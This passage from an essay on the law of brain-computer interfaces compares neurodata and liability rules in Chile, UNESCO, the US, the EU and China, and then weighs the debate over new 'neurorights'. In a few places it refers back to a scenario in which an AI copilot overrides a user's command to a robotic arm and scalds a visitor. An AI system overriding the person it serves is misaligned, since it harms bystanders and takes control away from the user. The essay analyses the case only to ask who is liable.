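| Chile's constitutional amendment | In force since 2021 | Mental integrity and privacy | No |
| Chile's Emotiv ruling | Decided in 2023 | Privacy | No |
| UNESCO's Recommendation | Adopted in 2025, not binding | Privacy and ethics | Sets no liability rule |
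| US state laws on neural data | In force or due by 2028 | Privacy | No |
| US MIND Act | In committee in June 2026 | A study of neural data | No |
| FDA guidance on implanted BCIs | Issued in 2021, not binding | Safety | Sets no liability rule |
| EU AI Act | Applies in part | Manipulation and safety | Indirectly, through logs and human oversight |
| EU medical-device rules | In force | Safety | No |
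| EU product liability directive | For products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Compensation | Partly, in claims against makers |
| China's ethics guidelines for BCI research | Issued in 2024, not binding | Research ethics | In general terms |

Chile's amendment, *Ley Núm. 21.383* (Diario Oficial, 2021), requires science and technology to respect people's physical and mental integrity, and requires legislators to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Guido Girardi, one of the senators who proposed it, later bought an Insight EEG headset from the American company Emotiv. According to the court's case summary, *Girardi/Emotiv Inc* (2025), he used a free licence, which didn't let him export his own recordings from the company's cloud.

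Girardi sued, and on 9 August 2023 the Supreme Court ruled in his favour and ordered Emotiv to delete his data. Bravo Alliende (2024), in *La deferencia judicial a las agencias expertas*, adds that the court told the authorities to make sure the sale and use of the headset followed the rules. According to The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (2026), no court had previously found that a consumer neurotechnology company had violated someone's constitutional rights by failing to protect brain data. José Muñoz, who wrote that article, contributed to a brief supporting Girardi. The case was about privacy, but a user might also need access to her recordings to defend herself after an injury.

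UNESCO's General Conference adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in Samarkand in November 2025 (Debnath, 2026, *From Data Privacy To Mental Privacy*). It asks for stronger protection of neural data and other data that can reveal mental states. ETV Bharat's *UNESCO Recognises Neural Data As Sensitive* (2026) points out that the Recommendation has no legal force until countries put it into their own law.

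Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026) lists Vermont as the fifth US state to classify neural data as sensitive, after California, Colorado, Connecticut and Montana. Delaware followed in September with a law that, from January 2027, requires companies to get consent before processing such data, according to Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation*. The details vary by state. Mondaq's *You Read My Mind* explains that Colorado's definition covers data that a company uses, or intends to use, to identify someone. Signals that only steer an arm may fall outside that definition.

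Vermont came closest to regulating the machine's share of a joint action. An early version of a second bill, Vermont General Assembly's *H.814* (2026), defined "consciousness bypass" and, according to BillTrack50, would have banned devices that bypass people's conscious decisions without their consent. The final law, *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), lists six rights, including freedom of thought and protection from unauthorised manipulation of brain activity. It has no definitions or rule on liability, but a state council must propose definitions by 15 January 2027. Even the early version might not have covered the scald, because the copilot overrode the user's command to the arm without acting on her brain.

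Congress has done less. The MIND Act would require the Federal Trade Commission to study how the law should protect neural data, but the bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *MIND Act of 2025*. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in January 2027. Antonopoulos notes in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the commission can't directly regulate medical devices, which are the FDA's job. The FDA's 2021 guidance advises companies on testing implanted BCIs for people with paralysis or amputation, but it doesn't cover who pays when one injures somebody.

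The EU's AI Act bans systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Its preamble mentions interfaces between machines and brains. The ban wouldn't cover an unintended mistake about a cup, and it probably wouldn't cover the paid wine recommendation described earlier, because a poor choice of wine isn't significant harm. As adopted in 2024, the Act also requires AI in many medical devices to keep automatic logs and allow human oversight, but these requirements don't apply yet. The EU's separate medical-device rules place implants in the highest risk class and require evidence that they are safe and work as intended.

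The new EU product liability directive would be more useful to the visitor. It treats software as a product and requires courts to consider whether a product can keep learning after its sale. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and if the maker refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. A company that had thrown away its logs would be in a stronger position than one that refused to hand them over, so a duty to keep logs matters.

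China's 2024 guidelines advise researchers to avoid BCIs that replace or weaken human decision-making. This is relevant to the copilot's share of an action, but the guidelines are for research and don't divide liability. China's privacy law requires consent for the use of sensitive personal information, including medical data. Its medical-device regulator decides whether products such as NEO are safe enough to sell.

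### Whether people need new "neurorights"

In 2017 the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste and colleagues called for international treaties to include "neurorights", which would protect people's privacy, identity and ability to choose their own actions. Supporters think older laws leave gaps because their drafters didn't expect companies to record or alter brain activity. Mondaq's *Neurodata On The Regulatory Radar* reports that a British citizens' jury of 20 people wanted a separate legal category for brain data. The jurors were surprised that British law doesn't automatically give such data the protection it gives the most sensitive personal information.

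Critics reply that people already have rights to privacy, freedom of thought and mental integrity. Christoph Bublitz, the lead author of the 2018 paper on liability, argued in *Novel Neurorights* (2022) that lawyers should develop these rights before inventing vaguer ones. But he also supports strict regulation. In *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* (2025), he, Chandler and colleagues call for a halt to non-medical implants until researchers understand their effects on the mind. In *Neuroderechos en Chile*, Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri criticise Chile's amendment, the bill meant to implement it and the Emotiv ruling.

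The ruling doesn't settle the dispute, because Girardi might have won without the amendment. The court relied on the ordinary right to privacy as well as the right to mental integrity that the amendment had expanded.

Muñoz would regulate brain data according to how people use it. This seems sensible, because a company can do the same harm with a guess about someone's mood whether the guess comes from an EEG headset or from her typing. Delaware's law moves in this direction by protecting some inferences drawn from other data. *Governing neuro-AI*, a September 2026 statement by the European Commission's Ethics Advice Mechanism, goes further and argues that governments have to look beyond data to the whole system of devices, models and companies.

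A right to choose one's own actions could help the user complain about an arm that keeps overriding her, but it would do little for the visitor, whose claim depends on whose command moved the arm and whether a safer design was available. A specific duty to keep the log and share it with both of them would help more, and legislators could add it to existing safety law without agreeing on what a neuroright is.
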